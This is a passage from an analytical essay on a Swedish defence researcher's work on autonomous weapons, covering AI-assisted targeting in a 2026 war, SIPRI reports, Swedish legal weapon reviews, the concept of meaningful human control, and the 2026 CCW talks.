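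This bears out Hagström's expectation that decision support would be a suitable use. It also suggests that machine learning can play a part in an attack even when the weapon itself doesn't use it. O'Connor (2026) reported in Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that US and Israeli forces used Maven to help them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's rate is about one target every 86 seconds. Many people work on targets at the same time, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each, but former officials told Newsweek that people may be unable to keep up.

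They also said the systems had largely performed as programmed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the systems mainly serve to generate as many valuable targets as possible and do not address whether more strikes bring victory. Scheftelowitsch had warned in 2019 that a computer will follow exactly the goal its operator has defined.

On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the intelligence record. In Hagström's scheme, the fault would lie in the model of the surroundings, and a better "decision" calculator would not have helped.

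In this case the data existed but were out of date, which differs from the shortage of data he described. Planners with a paper list could have made the same mistake, and it is unclear how much Maven contributed to the choice of this target. But a faster system makes it more likely that forces will act on an old record before anyone checks it.

### SIPRI's 2025 paper on escalation

Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer published *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* with SIPRI in June 2025. They cite other chapters of the 2019 volume, but not Hagström's. They raise technical concerns much like his, that models are opaque, fail in unfamiliar conditions and can be manipulated by an enemy. But Hagström mainly asked whether a system is fit for use, whereas they start from the fact that armed forces already use AI and ask how it affects the people in charge.

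One of their main concerns is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without examining it. They cite the same Patriot study as Hagström. In their view, people who fully understand a system's logic may still fail to check its recommendations, because they have too little time or the data are too complex. If so, the transparent models that Hagström wanted would solve only part of the problem.

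Chernavskikh and Palayer also distinguish between predictions based on physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, and predictions of what an opponent intends. AI may do very well at the first kind but fail at the second. Hagström's chapter helps explain the difference. No equations describe an opponent's intentions, and there have been too few nuclear crises to provide much data. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite a 2024 experiment with fictional crises in which large language models often chose more escalatory options than human participants did. The researchers couldn't find out why because the models were opaque.

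Chernavskikh and Palayer see another danger in conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear forces. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, and in 2024 Russia added unmanned aircraft to the aerospace attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons. Greater autonomy could make such attacks more effective and tempt a state that fears for its arsenal to strike first. They expect this to affect small arsenals most, since large ones are likely to survive an attack for now.

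One of the remedies they suggest is training operators to challenge recommendations and compare several sources. As with the Phalanx procedures, control then depends on what people do before an attack. But an officer with hundreds of proposed targets can usually check the data only against other data, whereas a Phalanx crew can look around the ship.

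## His part in legal reviews and policy work in Geneva and Stockholm

Most of Hagström's policy work has been advising others, so his own contribution is hard to identify. The clearest exception is a panel on the legal review of autonomous weapons, which SIPRI held at the Palais des Nations in Geneva on 10 April 2018, during a week of CCW talks. Vincent Boulanin, who had co-written a SIPRI report on such reviews four months earlier, moderated the panel. The account of the event comes from Digital Watch, whose reporter mostly paraphrased the speakers.

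Netta Goussac, a legal adviser at the ICRC, praised Article 36 but regretted that it gives states no guidance on how to carry out a review. She said each state needs its own procedure and few have one. She urged states to start reviews early in a weapon's development and to examine both where their forces would use it and the data on its likely effects.

Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 wanted reviewers to look for human control, meaning how directly people are involved in what the weapon does. He asked for several ways to control the weapon, so that it is easy to establish who is accountable. He admitted that control depends on accurate information about where, for how long and for what purpose the weapon will operate, which users don't always have.

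Hagström began by dismissing "AI", "autonomy" and "automation" as buzzwords that mean nothing to a technician. He said AI is "a solution to problems we don't know how to solve yet". He repeated that a system becomes unpredictable outside its design space, and added that perfect predictability is impossible for autonomous weapons. He therefore recommended extensive testing and competent operators, and said a state should at least understand what its weapon might do.

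A reviewer could use this advice. Ahlström's 2020 report to the Swedish foreign ministry, *Dödliga autonoma vapensystem* (lethal autonomous weapon systems), describes how Sweden reviews weapons. A delegation has reviewed them since 1974, three years before states adopted Article 36. It has at most eight members, drawn from two ministries, the Armed Forces, the procurement agency and FOI. These agencies must notify it as early as possible of any project to study, develop, buy or modify a weapon. If a weapon fails the review, the delegation asks the agency to change the design, restrict the weapon's use, modify the method of fighting or consider another weapon.

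If the weapon were a munition that circles over an area and homes in on enemy radar, a reviewer following Hagström's advice would ask which radars, terrain and weather the model covers, and whether the munition can distinguish an air-defence radar from one at a civilian airport. The developers would test it both near the limits of those conditions and well within them. If it performed badly beyond some point, the delegation could ask to restrict its use there, and the Armed Forces would have to teach crews where that point is.

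But the reviewer would still have no standard for failing a weapon. If no autonomous weapon is perfectly predictable, a lawyer needs to know how much unpredictability is too much, and more testing does not establish that limit.

Ahlström also notes that a review concerns normal use, and that states have no duty to analyse misuse or use outside the intended area. A weapon with a very narrow design space could therefore pass review, but its commander would have to keep it inside that space while an enemy tried to draw it out. The audience in Geneva raised the related problem that lawyers cannot carry out a new review on the spot whenever the surroundings change.

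### The Swedish working group of 2019–2020

On 7 October 2019 the foreign ministry's delegation for international law and disarmament set up a working group to propose how Sweden could best pursue an effective ban on lethal autonomous weapons that are incompatible with international law. Christer Ahlström, director of the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, chaired the group, and Hagström was one of the 13 members.

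Seven of the 13 came from the defence ministry, the Armed Forces or FOI, which sent three people. SIPRI, the Swedish Red Cross and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom sent one each. The group met six times, and Ahlström, who is solely responsible for the text, signed the report on 25 May 2020.

The technical chapter closely resembles Hagström's earlier publications. Ahlström likewise rejects a technical distinction between automatic and autonomous systems and warns against describing machines in human terms. The chapter also uses Hagström's term "design space" and illustrates it with a car's cruise control, whose model links the speed and the distance to the car ahead with the brake and the accelerator.

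Hagström may have written this chapter, but the report does not name its drafters. Two of his FOI colleagues were also in the group. An earlier working group had concluded in 2016 that nobody could define these weapons in technical terms, because autonomy is not a single technology.

Ahlström compares the debate with the one that arose when armies introduced artillery, when people objected that firing blind broke the ethical norms of the time. A shell can count as a simple autonomous weapon for the minute or more between firing and impact, because nobody controls it in flight. In his account, artillery stopped being controversial once armies had methods to ensure that they fired at targets whose position and character they knew. Crews exercise control before firing by checking the equipment, the situation and the likely consequences.

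The comparison with artillery works well for control in advance, which is also how Hagström explained the Phalanx gun, but less well for weapons that search for targets. Artillery was acceptable because its users had to know the target's position, and a searching weapon is meant to attack targets whose position nobody knew at launch.

Homing missiles fall between the two. More than 40 states develop them, and an operator always fires one at a target chosen in advance. The missile's seeker has a limited range and may not detect the target at launch. An anti-ship missile can fly hundreds of kilometres, so modern ones can receive updates on the way. The missile destroys itself if the seeker finds nothing.

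Bonus, a Franco-Swedish artillery shell, has more freedom, because gunners fire it at an area and its sensor searches there for combat vehicles. The Israeli Harpy and Harop are loitering munitions, which can circle for hours searching for air-defence radars. An operator can steer them, but they can also attack by themselves for a limited time within a preset area.

Despite these examples, Ahlström writes in the introduction that nobody seems to have developed or fielded a *fully* autonomous weapon, but an appendix lists "existing autonomous weapon systems". The difference depends entirely on the word "fully", which the report never clearly defines. Bonus and Harpy are already autonomous weapons by the ICRC's working definition.

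### Which weapons could be unlawful

Ahlström judges whether a weapon is lawful by its effects. The law forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, or that do widespread, lasting and severe damage to the environment. Most existing systems with autonomous functions attack radars, missiles, vehicles or ships, and they may be more precise than older weapons. He therefore finds it hard to argue that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate by definition. He also doesn't consider lethality itself unlawful, since killing enemy soldiers is a legitimate way to weaken an enemy in war.

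His main example of a weapon that might be unlawful is a fully autonomous sentry gun. Several states have developed guns that can detect, aim at and attack people who approach a border or a base, but in 2020 their users kept them under remote human control. If such a gun fired by itself and could not tell soldiers from civilians, using it would be indiscriminate unless its users took special precautions. A fence and warnings like those used around minefields might be enough in an empty border zone, but would hardly be enough near a village.

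He suggests that Sweden could propose a preventive ban on using fully autonomous weapons against people if the weapons cannot make that distinction. This would add little to the law, because Additional Protocol I already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and Ahlström considers the prohibition of indiscriminate weapons binding even on states outside the protocol. The ban would be useful because it would name a specific category of weapon, which makes a violation harder to deny. That category would probably include the drones that, according to a Ukrainian manufacturer, hunted soldiers near Chasiv Yar with instructions to destroy everything they met.

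The ICRC's 2021 proposal goes much further, since it would ban autonomous weapons that target people even if the weapons could tell soldiers from civilians. Ahlström's text instead gives considerable weight to military need. According to the text, a ban on future weapons could limit Sweden's ability to resist an attacker, and autonomous functions are probably necessary against an attacker with larger forces.

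### Human control as an undefined concept

By 2020 most of the debate had moved from defining the weapons to defining "meaningful human control", the human influence over force that many states and campaigners want to keep. Three months before Ahlström signed his report, FOI published a study of the concept, *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Musco Eklund, 2020). It was a master's project, and the Armed Forces were FOI's customer. Hagström supervised it with Per Bergling of Umeå University and the two FOI colleagues who sat with him in the working group, Jessica Appelgren and Tam Beran.

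Musco Eklund compared how states and organisations used the term and found seven recurring elements:

- control of the context in which the weapon operates
- understanding of the weapon
- understanding of the environment
- predictability and reliability
- supervision and the ability to intervene
- accountability
- ethical considerations.

The study also tested the concept against the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Police work and some military operations fall under human rights law, which permits lethal force in far fewer situations than the law of armed conflict does. The concept therefore also requires that somebody be able to judge which body of law applies before using the weapon.

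Musco Eklund concluded that the concept was still too poorly defined to be the basis of any regulation. The main actors agreed on the words but not on whether weapons may select and attack targets by themselves, or whether an operator must always be able to call off an attack. Strictly requiring that ability could prohibit weapons that hardly anyone objects to, such as ordinary artillery shells, which nobody can recall once they are fired.

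The conclusion fits Hagström's preference for precise technical language, but a supervisor is not responsible for a student's findings. The conclusion may also set too strict a standard for a legal concept. Commanders already have to judge whether civilian harm is "excessive", a term no treaty defines numerically, and states still regard the rule as binding. Vagueness is a better reason to keep working on the definition than to delay all regulation.

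Some of that work was under way for SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written with the ICRC and published in June 2020. It proposed three types of control: limits on the weapon, such as its types of target; limits on the environment of use; and arrangements that let people supervise and intervene. Ahlström, who cites the work as forthcoming, adds that more of one type can make up for less of another.

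He also points out that in 1907 states prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. States regulated an "automatic" weapon by limiting how long it could act without supervision, and they didn't need a theory of autonomy to do so.

### What the working group proposed

Ahlström writes that Sweden could take the position that existing law is sufficient, that it is essentially sufficient but needs clarification, or that it is insufficient. He recommends the second position. He says Sweden should seek a document, adopted by consensus in the CCW, that gives an authoritative interpretation of sufficient human control. It should also support expert work and conferences on the subject and consult closely with like-minded states. The ban on certain anti-personnel weapons would come only later.

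He suggests that the expert work could go through FOI and SIPRI. Both had people in the group, which is natural in a country with few specialists, but it means that some of the experts stood to gain from the advice.

His main argument is that a treaty without Russia, the United States and China would hardly be effective, because they lead the technology and see no need for new law. He thinks the riskiest choice would be to declare the law insufficient when there is little chance of improving it, presumably because this would suggest that the weapons are now poorly regulated. This is a reasonable argument about diplomacy, but it doesn't show that existing law is sufficient, which depends on what the rules require.

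Members of civil society groups favoured other routes, such as the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. Ahlström replied that the great military powers tend to stay outside treaties made that way. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines had 164 parties in 2020, but the United States, Russia, China and India had not joined. He wrote that consensus is slower and produces weaker texts, but that the agreements can be more stable.

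### Reviewing and advising for SIPRI

Hagström has also commented on at least three SIPRI reports before publication. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) thank him as one of three peer reviewers, with Raj Madhavan and Ludovic Righetti, who had spoken at Versoix. The report found that existing weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves were mostly defensive, and that loitering munitions were the only offensive type known to do so.

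In their report, Boulanin and Verbruggen advised the CCW experts to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" rather than autonomous weapons as a category, and to learn from the aerospace and car industries. Hagström had made similar arguments in 2016, but they take full responsibility for the report and may well have reached these views without him.

Bruun (2024), in *Towards a Two-tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thanks Hagström and 18 others for comments and discussions. The approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and uses and limit the rest. To find out what experts would prohibit or limit, SIPRI gathered them in Stockholm in January 2024 and presented them with two hypothetical loitering munitions, one for attacking armoured vehicles and one for attacking people. They disagreed about permissible targets, use near civilians and some methods of processing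 data, including machine learning. They seemed to agree that humans must remain responsible for targeting decisions. Hagström is not listed as a participant.

The most recent of the three, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), lists him among nine outside experts thanked for feedback. The paper compares weapons that attack by themselves with software that only advises people. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can kill at once, whereas the same error in advisory software does harm only if somebody acts on it, though automation bias can shrink that difference. Blanchard and Bruun ask states to consider separate talks on advisory software.

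An acknowledgement shows only that somebody gave comments, not what the comments were, whether the authors followed them, or whether the person agrees with the result. Bruun also thanks Moyes and Goussac, the other two speakers from the 2018 panel. Moyes wants stricter rules than anything Hagström has proposed in public, so it is unlikely that all three endorsed every recommendation.

### The CCW talks and Sweden in late 2026

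Ahlström expected the CCW experts to finish by the 2021 review conference and thought further extensions unlikely, but they were still working five years later. The next review conference, in November 2026, was supposed to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty, but the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate for one, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

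The talks broke down shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

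Support for new law has nevertheless grown a good deal. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In 2020 the campaign had listed 30 states in favour of a ban, though the two figures are not quite comparable, since a binding instrument could regulate these weapons without banning them all.

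The new mandate is fairly close to what Ahlström recommended for Sweden in 2020, a consensus document that keeps the military powers in the negotiations. But requiring consensus also lets a single state delay or weaken the text.

Sweden's position in late 2026 is unclear, and searches found no Swedish statement from the conference. In 2020 Ahlström placed Sweden among the more active states in a European majority that did not consider a binding instrument possible, necessary or even desirable. He named Belgium in the same group. By November 2026 Belgium was one of seven states leading the push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, so the 2020 grouping is weak evidence of Sweden's current position.
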